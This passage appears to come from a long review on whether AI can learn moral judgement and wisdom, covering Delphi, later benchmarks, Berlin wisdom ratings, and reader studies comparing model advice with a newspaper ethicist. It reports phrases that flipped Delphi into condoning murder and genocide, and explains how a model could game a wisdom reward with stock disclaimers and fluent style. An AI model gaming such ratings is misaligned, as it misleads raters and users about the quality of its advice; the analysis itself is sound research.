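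Jiang and colleagues used templates to turn each rule into several examples. Some gave the action alone, some phrased it as a question, and some included the original situation. They also reversed rules to make false statements for the model to reject. For example, the correct response to "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" is "no, it is kind".

| Source | What the model sees | Examples |
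|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Actions to judge | 971,620 |
| Social Chemistry | Statements to accept or reject | 477,514 |
| Moral Stories | Good and bad actions from short stories | 144,000 |
| Scruples | Pairs of actions to compare | 28,296 |
| Social Bias Frames | Online posts, many of them offensive | 28,242 |
| ETHICS | Clear-cut everyday scenarios | 20,948 |

Social Chemistry has about 292,000 rules of thumb, and they account for 87% of the 1.7 million examples, or roughly five examples per rule. So people made far fewer than 1.7 million separate judgements. The people who made them were also much alike. Jiang and colleagues describe them as mainly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States.

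The base model was a version of T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, that other researchers had already fine-tuned on common-sense questions. Delphi started from this version because moral judgements often depend on ordinary facts. For example, knowing what a live wire does helps explain why nobody should ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin.

### What the scores show

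Delphi scored 92.8% on items it hadn't seen in training. In the 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues compare this with 79.5% for GPT-4, then a leading general model, and conclude that developers need to teach AI systems morality explicitly.

The 92.8% is an average of two scores. For each of the two main kinds of query, three crowdworkers read Delphi's answers to 1,000 items and voted on whether each answer was plausible. They accepted 91.2% of its verdicts on actions and 94.3% of its replies to statements. On a harder version of the task, the model had to label each action as good, bad or a matter of personal discretion, and it matched the stored label only 80.4% of the time. When the researchers merged "good" with "discretionary", the score rose to 93.5%, compared with 66.1% for always choosing the more common of the two remaining labels. About two thirds of the model's errors on the harder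 version were therefore confusions between good and discretionary actions. That distinction matters to Willa, who wants to know whether her daughter ought to forgive the debt or is simply free to do so.

The comparison with GPT-4 also gave Delphi an advantage, because GPT-4 got no examples of the task. GPT-3, an older and weaker model, outscored GPT-4 with 82.8% once the researchers put thirty examples in its prompt. GPT-3 probably did better because the examples showed it what sort of answer the crowdworkers would accept, not because it had better moral judgement. Some of Delphi's lead over GPT-4 must have the same cause.

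Another experiment suggests that the model needed few examples. Jiang and colleagues trained a smaller version of T5 on 0.1% of the data, around 1,400 examples, and it reached 86.9%. All the remaining data added only about six points. This is probably partly because the model had already picked up most of what it needed from its original training text, and partly because most of the test was easy. The mix of examples mattered more than their number. Training on simple actions such as "speaking" gave 87.1%, while a set one seventh the size that also had actions in context, like "speaking loudly in a library", gave 89.7%. This is encouraging for anyone collecting demonstrations of wise advice, because it suggests that a modest number of varied cases could be more useful than a huge number of similar ones.

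The most demanding test used 259 situations that the researchers wrote themselves, starting from a simple action and adding or changing details. Delphi got 88.7% right, against 75.4% for GPT-3 at its best. Some of the answers are impressive:

- Killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save a child is okay, and killing a bear to please a child is wrong.
- Ignoring a phone call from a friend is rude, unless the two of you have just had a fight.
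- Mowing the lawn late at night is fine if you live in the middle of nowhere.

A list of forbidden words couldn't produce these verdicts, because "child" appears in two of the bear examples and the verdict depends on what the killing does for the child.

### Phrases that flip the verdict

Visitors to the website soon found phrases that changed Delphi's answer when they shouldn't have. The blog AI Weirdness, in *Stealing a giraffe from the zoo?*, reported that Delphi would condone all sorts of crimes, including murder, if the user added "if I really want to". Adding "without apologizing" made Delphi call it rude to walk through a door or sit in a chair. Jiang and colleagues list similar failures. Delphi judged that genocide was "okay" if it created jobs, and that torturing a cat was okay "if others don't see it".

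Delphi also handled numbers badly. It rated practising the drums as okay at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30. The Japan Times (2021) described a test by the psychologist Joseph Austerweil in which Delphi rated killing one person as acceptable to save 100 others but not to save 101. The Carnegie Council found that Delphi rated spending 15 million dollars on Christmas presents for one's own children as acceptable, but not 15 billion.

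Jiang and colleagues suggest that harmless phrases which usually accompany good actions can change Delphi's verdict on a bad one. This probably happens partly because people who describe a quarrel to an advice column mention the details they think matter, and the crowdworkers then wrote rules about those details. If nearly every detail in the training text bears on the judgement, a model can do well by treating every detail as relevant. AI Weirdness similarly guesses that if somebody had to specify "without apologizing", somebody presumably expected an apology.

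Held-out items from the same sources wouldn't expose this habit, because they also contain few irrelevant details. The 259 written situations wouldn't expose much of it either if the researchers mostly added details that ought to change the answer. Willa's letter would be full of irrelevant details and would leave out a relevant one.

### What a perfect score would mean

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) wrote the most thorough critique of Delphi, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*. They point out that a model trained with a supervised loss on crowd judgements can at best give the same spread of judgements as a poll of the people who supplied the data, taken when they supplied it.

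A model that matched the poll perfectly and always gave its most likely answer would agree with the majority every time, whether or not the majority was right. An exceptionally wise judge who agreed with the crowd on nine items in ten, and on the tenth saw something that most people miss, would score 90%, which is lower than Delphi's score.

Agreement with crowd labels measures how well a system predicts a particular group's first reaction to a short text. This takes a lot of social knowledge, but a system can do it without any ability to weigh competing considerations, because the test consists mostly of everyday actions, and most of those have a usual verdict. The ETHICS scenarios even exclude divisive questions by design. Practical wisdom matters most on the questions where such a test has the fewest items or the least reliable labels.

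### Averages and shared errors

Talat and colleagues also object to averaging. They recall a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was very close. They argue that morality has nothing like the ox's weight, which anyone can check. Jiang and colleagues answer that their method is useful whether or not there are moral truths. If there are, pooling many judgements may approach them, as pooled guesses approach the number of marbles in a jar. If there aren't, the pooled judgements still describe the moral common sense that people share.

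The comparison with marbles needs an assumption about errors. Let $t$ be the true answer, $b$ an error that everybody shares, and $e_i$ the personal error of guesser $i$. The average of $n$ guesses is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(t+b+e_i)=t+b+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i$$

If the personal errors are independent and average out to zero, the last term shrinks as $n$ grows, but $b$ stays the same however many people take part. $b$ may be close to zero for an ox, but there is good reason to think it often isn't for moral questions. Talat and colleagues note that a majority in some parts of Europe is hostile to Roma people, and that whole societies once accepted slavery.

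Jiang and colleagues tried to measure shared prejudice in Delphi. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every disagreement as a sign of bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them overall and with 6.1% of those about economic status, but with none about gender or sexual orientation. When the statements said people "should have" the right, the rate fell to 0.2%, so some of the disagreement may reflect how the world is rather than how people think it should be.

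This is an easy test because it states each right outright. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Delphi's public website returned "it's okay" for a white man walking towards you at night and a plainly racist answer for a black man. Delphi's knowledge of other cultures was also patchy. It correctly judged a kiss on the cheek to be normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it judged eating with the left hand to be normal in India, where many people find it offensive.

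Rawls had foreseen this problem, and by 1971 he was arguing that ethics must "work from both ends", with principles of justice and popular judgements correcting each other. Jiang and colleagues built two systems in this spirit. For one of them, Delphi+, they chose 78,131 queries from the website, many about race and gender, had crowdworkers correct the answers, and trained on the corrected answers. Disagreement with the human rights statements fell from 1.3% to 0.7%.

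The other system, Delphi-Hybrid, adds moral rules. Given "mass genocide for greater good", it collects Delphi's verdicts on the whole phrase, its paraphrases and its parts, along with the verdicts of ten rules, such as "do not kill", from the philosopher Bernard Gert. A program then finds the largest set of verdicts that don't contradict each other, giving extra weight to those on the whole phrase, and takes a majority vote among them. Delphi alone rated the phrase neutral, but the verdicts from the paraphrases and the rule against killing were negative, and so was the final answer. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points on difficult queries from the website and fell by 2 points on ordinary Norm Bank items. The rules are valuable for catching monstrous errors, but they would be less help to Willa, whose problem is that two reasonable principles conflict.

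### Describing morality and pronouncing on it

Jiang and colleagues say Delphi is meant to be descriptive. They argue that it predicts what people would say, much as the World Values Survey reports what people in different countries believe, and that nobody accuses the survey of telling people what to believe. Talat and colleagues reply that a system which outputs moral judgements can't avoid reinforcing norms, whatever its makers intend.

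The critics seem to have the better case here, at least about the public website. Readers of a survey learn that 70% of respondents disapprove of something, whereas Delphi's users saw "it's wrong", with no mention of who thought so or how many disagreed. Jiang and colleagues also used Delphi to pick the more morally acceptable continuation of a story, and other researchers used it to steer agents in text games away from harmful actions. These experiments are sensible, but each uses Delphi's predictions as a moral standard. The defence holds for Delphi as a research instrument, and its makers warned users not to take advice from it.

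Talat and colleagues make a second, weaker charge, that training on conflicting opinions can only produce a self-contradictory ethics. Jiang and colleagues point out that moral philosophers routinely begin with conflicting intuitions and work towards consistency, though they admit that Delphi doesn't do this work itself.

Delphi's critics call such systems "unsafe at any accuracy" because their deepest worry would remain even if Delphi made no mistakes. People revise their ethics by arguing, and somebody has to answer for a judgement. A crowdworker can defend her view or change it, but once a model has blended it with thousands of others, nobody answers for the result. Much of this also applies to an AI adviser, although if the adviser gives its reasons, Willa can at least argue with them.

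### Sixty-nine ways of testing moral competence

Researchers have continued to test language models much as Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one have the models give verdicts, and 52 compare the answers with a supposed ground truth, such as crowd labels or expert opinion. Snoswell and colleagues think no such truth is available outside extreme cases, because reasonable people disagree about most moral problems of any complexity.

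Snoswell and colleagues are more worried about the cases. In almost every paper, the experimenter has already picked out the facts that matter and written them up in a few sentences. They compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and grading it on the last 1%. They found only one paper that gave a model raw information to sift, and only three that tested whether a model could tell that it needed to know more. A model would need this last skill to ask why the son stopped paying.

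They propose replacing ground truth with a standard of reasonableness. A reasonable system gives verdicts within an acceptable range, backs them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike, and makes only understandable mistakes. Delphi does badly by this standard despite its 92.8%. It gives no reasons, the drum practice example shows that it doesn't treat similar cases alike, and its answer about genocide and jobs isn't an understandable mistake. About half of the 69 papers asked models to justify their verdicts, but none checked whether the justification had actually produced the verdict. Training on stated reasons as well as choices raises the same question.

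Philosophers now often separate moral performance, which means giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which means giving them for appropriate reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) credits this distinction to Haas and colleagues, who warn of a "facsimile problem": a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their related concern that one model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints.

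### General models since Delphi

General models have improved a lot since 2021, when GPT-3 approved of exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child. Zhu and Lazar observe in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) that ordinary pre-training, instruction tuning and RLHF were enough for at least some moral reasoning. If so, Jiang and colleagues were wrong to think that a model needs a special moral textbook, and their own experiment with 1,400 examples was already some evidence against that view.

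Zhu and Lazar re-examined MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas for which philosophers listed the points a good analysis should cover. Thirteen models covered 70.9% of the points on average when they wrote free-form analyses. Zhu and Lazar then asked models to write the lists themselves, as the philosophers had. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.6's lists included 89.0% of the philosophers' points, compared with 70.9% for its free-form analyses.

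The models' lists also included many points that the philosophers had left out, a large share of them classed as "practical wisdom or framing". Reminders to separate fact from assumption, for instance, appeared 371 times in the models' lists only and 55 times in the philosophers' lists only. Zhu and Lazar concede that some philosophers wouldn't count such points as moral considerations, but they are among the most useful on the list for an adviser to Willa.

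They also had GPT-5.4 rewrite the philosophers' criteria wherever it found them too specific, which it did for 44% of them, and the average score rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. This result is harder to interpret. Some of the original criteria may well have been unfair, but GPT-5.4 was also one of the models being tested. Under the new criteria, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0%, about the same as the largest ones. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) likens using models to judge other models' moral sensitivity to students marking each other's homework. It proposes adding irrelevant details to a case and checking whether the model still picks out the same morally important features, which requires no answer key.

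Delphi would have failed that check, and newer models have trouble with it too. Zhu and Lazar cite work by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. A current model is unlikely to approve of murder just because the user really wants to commit it, but an irrelevant detail can still change its judgement.

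Some evidence also suggests that the moral reasoning models write is partly a matter of style. Psychologists who follow Lawrence Kohlberg sort moral reasoning into six stages. Few adults consistently use the highest stages, which appeal to general principles. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports that 13 models used the language of the top two stages almost regardless of the dilemma, and that some of them chose actions that did not match their stated reasons. The paper attributes this to alignment training, though the evidence for that is only correlational. A crowdworker who saw only the text would have little reason to rate it lower.

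## Whether trained raters agree on what is wise

Direct training needs raters who can recognise wisdom in text. Paul Baltes, Ursula Staudinger and their colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin made the most developed attempt to test whether people can. From the 1980s on, they asked participants to talk through difficult problems and trained raters to score their answers.

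*Wisdom* (Baltes and Staudinger, 2000) lists seven properties that philosophical and cultural traditions attribute to wisdom. One is that people easily recognise wisdom when they meet it, although it is hard to achieve and to specify. If that's true, it would help direct training, because a developer could collect reliable ratings without having a theory of wisdom or finding raters who are wise themselves.

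### How the Berlin researchers scored an answer

An interviewer reads out a problem about an invented person. In one, a friend phones to say that he has decided to kill himself. In another, a 14-year-old girl wants to leave home immediately. The participant, who has practised thinking aloud, says what one should consider and do. Raters then read a transcript and score it from 1 to 7 on five criteria:

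- *Factual knowledge* of human nature, relationships and how lives develop.
- *Procedural knowledge*, such as ways to handle a conflict, give advice or fall back on a second plan.
- *Lifespan contextualism*, which means taking account of a person's age, family, work and culture, and of their past and future.
- *Relativism of values*, which means accepting that people have different priorities, though not that every value is as good as any other.
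- *Recognition and management of uncertainty*, which covers both admitting what one can't know and having some way to deal with it.

Baltes and Staudinger generally call an answer wise only if it scores high on all five, for example above 5 on each.

In published excerpts, two speakers respond to a problem about a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away. The low-scoring speaker says that the idea is crazy, that marriage at 15 is out of the question, and that someone must tell the girl so. The high-scoring speaker agrees that it is usually a bad idea but looks for exceptions, such as a girl who is terminally ill, has just lost her parents, or lives in another culture or period. This speaker also says that one should think about the girl's emotional state and how to talk to her.

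The second speaker has clearly thought harder. But in the excerpt she never says what the girl should do, and the first speaker's conclusion is probably right for nearly every 15-year-old who might ask. The criteria give speakers credit for the range of things they consider, but none of them covers whether the conclusion is correct.

The scoring looks better on the problem of the girl who wants to leave home. A top-scoring speaker first asks why she wants to leave. If there is violence or abuse, it may be necessary to help her move out at once. Otherwise the speaker would talk to her and her parents, and perhaps try a temporary separation. This is much like answer A to Willa, which begins by finding out why her son hasn't paid.

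### How closely the raters agreed

In *The Psychometric Location of Wisdom-Related Performance*, Staudinger, Lopez and Baltes (1997) gave three problems to 125 people from the Berlin area. Ten raters each learned one criterion in about six hours, practising until they agreed with the trainer, and then scored all 375 transcripts.

The raters' reliability averaged 0.71 and ranged from 0.57 to 0.89. The statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which is near 0 if the raters' scores have nothing in common and 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly. It describes the raters' pooled score, so a single rater is less reliable than the figure suggests. If two raters shared each criterion and their scores were equally spread out, a pooled reliability of $a$ implies a correlation between them of

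$$r=\frac{a}{2-a}=\frac{0.71}{1.29}\approx 0.55$$

In an Austrian study, *How to measure wisdom* (Glück, König and colleagues, 2013), two students scored 94 people's answers to one problem on each criterion. The correlations between their scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.72, which is respectable agreement for such a vague quality, though far from complete.

The raters may have agreed only because they were trained with the same manual, and such agreement would not show that the manual measures wisdom. But Staudinger and colleagues also report that in earlier studies the trained raters' scores correlated at 0.79 with how wise lay people found the same transcripts. The manual therefore seems to capture much of what untrained people mean by wisdom. This correlation is the best evidence in the Berlin work that developers could use ordinary raters.

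It is less clear what the raters were responding to. Correlations between scores on the five criteria range from about 0.50 to 0.77. In the 1997 study, different people scored different criteria, so the correlations can't be explained by one rater liking an answer and scoring it high on everything. The criteria may well be parts of one ability, as the researchers think, but the scores would also correlate if something else impressed every rater, such as how articulate the speaker was.

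### Whether high scorers are wise

Agreement among raters is called reliability. Validity is whether the scores measure what they are supposed to measure. Reliability limits validity because, under the usual assumptions of test theory, a score can't correlate with anything else more strongly than the square root of its reliability. With a reliability of 0.71, the limit is about 0.84. But high reliability doesn't guarantee validity. Raters could agree perfectly about how many words each speaker used, and the count might have nothing to do with wisdom.

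Clinical psychologists had outscored other professionals on the Berlin group's criteria for wisdom, though they averaged just 3.8, well below what the researchers call wise. They may have scored higher only because psychologists had written the criteria. To address this, Baltes, Staudinger and two colleagues published the group's main test of validity, *People nominated as wise*, in 1995. It compared older clinical psychologists with distinguished people whom others had nominated for their wisdom. A panel of non-psychologists considered 156 public figures and chose 21, none of them a psychologist.

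The nominees scored at least as well as the psychologists overall, and they scored highest of all the groups on the problem of the suicidal friend. Professional bias therefore probably doesn't explain the psychologists' high scores. The scores also match reputation, at least for 21 prominent people, although reputation is itself an opinion about who is wise.

Reputation and scores might also be linked because people who speak well find it easier both to seem wise to their neighbours and to score well with raters. Glück and colleagues asked newspaper readers and radio listeners in the Austrian province of Carinthia to nominate wise people they knew. The 47 nominees who took part had more education and larger vocabularies than other participants, but were no better at abstract reasoning. In Berlin, vocabulary correlated with wisdom scores at 0.34. Verbal ability can't be the whole explanation,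 because Staudinger and colleagues report that the expected differences between groups remained after they controlled for it. But the effect of verbal ability matters more for language models, which are all extremely fluent.

There was almost no evidence about conduct. Baltes and Staudinger acknowledge that they didn't know whether high scorers managed their own lives better, or whether other people sought their advice. The first gap matters less for a chatbot, which has no marriage or career to manage. The second is closer to what a developer needs to know, although people may also seek advice from someone who gives bad advice.

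Other tests of wisdom don't settle the matter either. Glück and colleagues compared the Berlin method with three questionnaires and found, as others had, that measures of wisdom correlate weakly with each other. A developer who switched from one measure to another could therefore be training for something different.

### Wisdom that depends on the situation

The psychologist Igor Grossmann, a co-author of Johnson and colleagues' article, measures a more ordinary kind of wisdom than the rare expertise the Berlin group studied. Grossmann (2023) reviews research on how situations, experience and culture affect wise thinking. On this view, most people reason wisely sometimes and foolishly at other times, so a score reflects how someone thought about a particular episode more than what kind of person they are.

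According to Knowable Magazine's *What is wisdom, and can it be taught?*, the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale covers intellectual humility, recognition of uncertainty and change, attention to several viewpoints, and the search for compromise. It doesn't cover factual knowledge about life, the first of the Berlin criteria. People score modestly higher if they write about their own troubles in the third person.

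The Berlin group found a larger effect of the same kind. Participants who discussed a problem with someone they knew, or imagined such a conversation, and then had time to think it over scored nearly one standard deviation higher. If scores are normally distributed, that would move an average participant above about 84% of the others. Developers who pay people to write demonstrations could copy this cheaply by having each writer discuss the letter with someone and wait before answering.

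Questionnaires can mismeasure wisdom because, according to Knowable Magazine, wise people may be too humble to give themselves high marks, while foolish people may not notice their own failings. A language model's answers can also mislead, because its training may have taught it to describe itself as humble.

Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, gave seven language models and 35 Polish experts (18 physicians and 17 psychologists) the same humility questionnaire, which has nine statements worth up to 5 points each. The models averaged 41.43 out of 45 and the experts 29.03.

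Both groups also judged invented cases of people with conditions such as autism or dyslexia. They rated how well each person functioned and decided whether the person needed constant or long-term care. Wodziński and colleagues found no significant relationship between the two answers in either group, although people with worse functioning would be expected to get more care. Participants with higher humility scores were no more consistent in their decisions. The samples were small, so the study could have missed a modest relationship. Still, the models scored much higher on humility without being visibly more coherent, and the researchers suspect that the questionnaire measures models' training to sound modest.

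The experts' disagreements are just as relevant to rating wisdom. Physicians and psychologists gave similar ratings of how well people functioned, but physicians approved care in an average of 3.67 out of ten cases and psychologists in 5.35. Interviews suggested that they differed because most physicians took "basic life needs" to mean things like eating, dressing and walking, while most psychologists included communication and relationships. A panel of only physicians might have agreed quite well, and a developer who saw only their scores would have had no reason to suspect that another profession read the question differently.

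### How experts agree when they judge AI

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) describes 809 measures of how chatbots treat their users. One, for example, is whether a chatbot encourages users to reflect on their own reasoning. One language model plays the user, the model under test replies, and a third model judges the conversation.

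The researchers asked 19 outside experts, in fields such as psychology and communication, to check a sample. For four of the measures, four or five experts judged the same conversations. Pairs of experts agreed 44.4% to 73.3% of the time, depending on the measure.

Raw percentages can flatter raters, because people who nearly always say "yes" will often agree by accident. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the disagreement that occurred, $D_o$, with the disagreement one would expect if the same verdicts were shuffled at random, $D_e$:

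$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose raters judge whether many replies to letters like Willa's are fair to both children, and say "yes" 80% of the time. Two verdicts picked at random would differ with probability $2\times0.8\times0.2=0.32$. If two raters judging the same reply differ 20% of the time, they agree on 80% of replies, but alpha is only $1-0.20/0.32=0.375$.

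Alpha ranged from 0.121 to 0.538 across the four ImpactBench measures. The experts disagreed 46% as often as chance would predict on the measure with the highest agreement, and 88% as often on the one with the lowest. The lowest was scaffolded learning, which means helping a learner work something out instead of doing it for them. It's often hard to say where a hint ends and an answer begins, so experts can reasonably disagree.

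These figures aren't directly comparable with the Berlin ones. Cronbach's alpha ignores a constant difference in severity, so if one rater scores three answers 2, 3 and 4 and another scores them 5, 6 and 7, alpha is still a perfect 1. The version of Krippendorff's alpha used for ImpactBench counts any difference in verdict as a full disagreement. The Berlin raters had also practised on examples until they agreed with a trainer. Some of the gap is due to method, and better instructions might well narrow it.

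The judge model matched the majority of the experts in 83.3% of cases. This is encouraging, but a majority can be as narrow as three to two, and a model that matches it learns nothing about the views of the two experts who disagreed.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also caution that agreement on a score doesn't show that it measures what it is meant to. In one of their own cases, for example, a simulated user was torn between a secure job and a better one far from family and friends, and demanded a definite answer. GPT-5.6 Terra told the user to turn down the offer, and the researchers count this as a failure because the model made the decision for the user. Many people would agree, but others would say that a good friend gives an opinion when pressed for one.

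### What a reward model would learn from these scores

Suppose a developer had Berlin-trained raters score thousands of answers to letters like Willa's, and trained a reward model on the scores. The model would learn what the raters had in common, including any shared fondness for articulate answers. Moderate reliability would be a smaller problem, because raters' accidental differences tend to cancel out over many answers.

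It would probably learn something useful too. It should rate answer A higher than answer B, because A asks for the missing fact and treats an unlucky son differently from an unwilling one, while B applies one maxim. It would also mark down the kind of flat dismissal that scored badly in Berlin.

But a model in training could raise its score more easily. The table lists the correlations between raters that Glück and colleagues found for each criterion, along with an invented sentence that a model might use to meet that criterion.

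| Criterion | Correlation between two raters | A sentence that might earn credit |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural knowledge | 0.72 | "Let them agree on small monthly instalments and review them at Easter." |
| Factual knowledge | 0.68 | "Siblings who argue about money are often arguing about who got more help from their parents." |
| Relativism of values | 0.61 | "Your children may simply care about different things." |
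| Uncertainty | 0.53 | "Every family is different, so I can't be sure how this would turn out." |
| Lifespan contextualism | 0.47 | "A lot depends on their ages and where they are in life." |

A model could write the last three sentences in reply to almost any letter about a family without understanding the letter. The first two need some content, but a language model has plenty, and a remark that is true of siblings in general can be wrong about Willa's children. Raters also agreed most on the two criteria that need content, though with only 94 transcripts the order could be partly due to chance.

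Uncertainty is the easiest criterion to fake. Glück and colleagues illustrate it with an idealised quotation in which the speaker, after talking for some time, admits to not knowing how any of it would work in a real situation. The speaker is being honest, but is only recognising uncertainty. Managing it would mean, for example, asking why the son stopped paying.

The way a developer combines the criteria also affects which answers are rewarded. An answer that scores 7 on four criteria and 2 on procedural knowledge averages 6, while one that scores 5.5 on everything averages 5.5. Only the second is wise by the Berlin rule, but a reward model trained on averages would score the first higher. That first answer might be eloquent but not help Willa work out what to do.

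The five criteria also don't directly measure whether the speaker cares about the people involved. Baltes and Staudinger had treated concern for others as part of nearly all of them, and by 2000 they were considering a separate criterion for it. That would address the omission, but raters would still have only the words to judge, and a model can write kind words as easily as modest ones.

Raters could catch some of this by scoring answers in pairs. In one letter, Willa doesn't say why her son has stopped paying. A second letter is identical except that she says he lost his job in March. A good adviser should be uncertain about his reasons only when answering the first. A stock disclaimer would appear in both answers, but a rater who saw only one could easily mistake it for humility.

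## Readers compare machine advice with human advice

The raters in Berlin had a manual and hours of practice, but most people who read advice have neither. Several research teams have shown such readers advice from a language model and from a person, without saying which was which, and asked them how good each piece was.

### GPT-4o and a newspaper columnist

The human adviser in these comparisons has usually been Kwame Anthony Appiah, a professor of philosophy and law at New York University who answers readers' moral questions in "The Ethicist", a New York Times column. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared his replies with advice from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated the advice on 50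 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, but found no significant difference in nuance.

In a companion study, 501 American adults rated short moral explanations by other Americans and by GPT-3.5, an older model. They again rated the model's explanations slightly higher.

Readers probably judged the five qualities at least partly separately, because if they had just favoured GPT-4o's replies overall, they would have rated them higher on nuance too. Nuance also seems the closest of the five to practical wisdom. The study found no significant difference in nuance between GPT-4o and Appiah, which doesn't prove that they were equally nuanced but gives no reason to think GPT-4o was more so.

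### Explaining why a robbery is wrong

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, used an easier task and weaker human writers. They showed American adults ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act, such as robbing someone at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, is or isn't wrong. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair. The other was the one trained raters had judged best from a class of 68 undergraduates taking introductory philosophy. Of the 299 people who finished the survey, 286 passed the attention checks.

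For each quality, the researchers counted the pairs on which a participant preferred GPT-4 and subtracted the pairs on which they preferred the student. Participants could also say they had no preference.

| Quality | Average lead for GPT-4, in pairs out of ten |
|---|---|
| More intelligent | 2.96 |
| More rational | 2.40 |
| Reader agrees more | 2.10 |
| More trustworthy | 1.54 |
| More virtuous | 1.17 |
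| Fairer | 1.12 |
| More compassionate | −0.01 |

A lead of 2.96 is about what a reader gives if she prefers GPT-4 on six or seven pairs and the student on the rest. Aharoni and colleagues describe the overall effect as large, on the basis of this statistic:

$$r=\frac{|z|}{\sqrt{N}}=\frac{10.88}{\sqrt{286}}\approx 0.64$$

Here $N$ is the number of participants, and $z$ comes from a test that uses the direction and rank order of their leads, not the sizes. A large $r$ therefore means that participants preferred GPT-4 quite consistently. Their preference wasn't very strong, though, with a median lead on overall quality of 1.4 pairs out of ten. The lead was widest on qualities that Aristotle might have attributed to cleverness, and there was no lead on compassion.

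Both passages about the robbery condemn it, so nobody could have preferred one for its verdict. The student writes that the robber hurt an innocent, hard-working man to feed an addiction, though the scenario doesn't say that the victim worked hard. GPT-4's passage gives more reasons and sounds like a textbook. It mentions the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy, and adds that spending the money on drugs "perpetuates a cycle of addiction and harm".

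Before being told, only seven participants guessed that a machine might have written some of the passages. Once they knew, 80% identified the machine's passage in more than half of the pairs. About 70% said the passages differed in word choice, and the same share mentioned length. GPT-4's passages were 25% longer on average, even though the researchers had capped their length. These differences were also present when participants rated the passages for virtue.

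### Separating what the advice says from how it sounds

A published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), objects that LLMs seem morally superior because of their style. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* likewise suggests that sophisticated wording may affect how intelligent a model seems. Aharoni and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection, writing that style and content may be hard to separate even in principle, because people infer meaning from word choice. Style may also have helped GPT-4o against Appiah. The Decoder reports that GPT-4o's advice contained more moral and positive language than Appiah's, and that this could explain part of its lead but not all of it.

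An experimenter could separate the two by rewriting each person's answer in the model's style and each of the model's answers in the person's. Suppose readers then gave these average scores out of seven, which are invented:

| | Columnist's style | Model's style |
|---|---|---|
| Columnist's content | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Model's content | 4.8 | 5.2 |

In either style, readers score the model's content 0.2 lower than the human's. The model's style adds 0.4, so its original answers score 5.2 and the human ones 5.0. A study of only the original answers would report that readers prefer the model and miss that the preference is due only to its style.

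Style can be part of good advice, though. If Willa tells her son that he is behaving badly, he may stop listening before she gets to the instalments, so a good adviser also helps her find words that he can bear to hear. An adviser who does this well deserves some credit for it. But a reader's score doesn't show how much of that credit was for the wording, and a model can recommend something foolish in equally kind words.

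In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) controlled for style by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. They also used 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after the model's release, so GPT-4 couldn't have learned his answers in training. They point out that Dillion and colleagues couldn't rule this out, because some of the columns in that study may date from before GPT-4o's training data ended.

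The Wharton researchers recruited 100 people online, 69 business students, and a panel of four pastors, a rabbi and 13 academics who work on ethical decisions. Some participants rated the usefulness of single pieces of advice from 1 to 7. GPT-4's advice averaged 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 points lower to 0.48 points higher, so the two scored about the same. Other participants saw both replies and had to choose the more useful one.

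| Group | Share of choices that went to GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Recruited online | 59.6% |
| Ethics experts | 55.5% |
| Business students | 51.3% |
| Everyone | 57% |

The experts' figure comes from only 11 people. Its confidence interval, converted from odds into probabilities, runs from about 34% to 75%, which is compatible with a clear preference among experts for either Appiah or the machine.

Readers rated GPT-4o slightly higher than Appiah when nobody matched the style of the replies, but GPT-4 had no clear lead when researchers did match it. This fits the style objection but supports it only weakly, because the two studies also used different models, dilemmas and questions. The researchers matched the style using one sample reply, which can't have removed every difference. Meincke and colleagues list this as a limitation. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York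 Times Advice Columnist*, Terwiesch adds that a sufficiently persuasive adviser can also persuade people that its advice is good.

In a second experiment, with 642 people, the same team tested how labelling the source of advice affects readers' judgements. Participants judged GPT-4's reply more useful in 46.8% of cases when both replies were labelled, and in 53.7% when neither was. The texts were identical, so the labels alone account for the difference of about seven points. A third group saw only the dilemmas and said whom they would rather ask for advice, which is a slightly different question from which reply was more useful. They chose an AI in 27.4% of cases.

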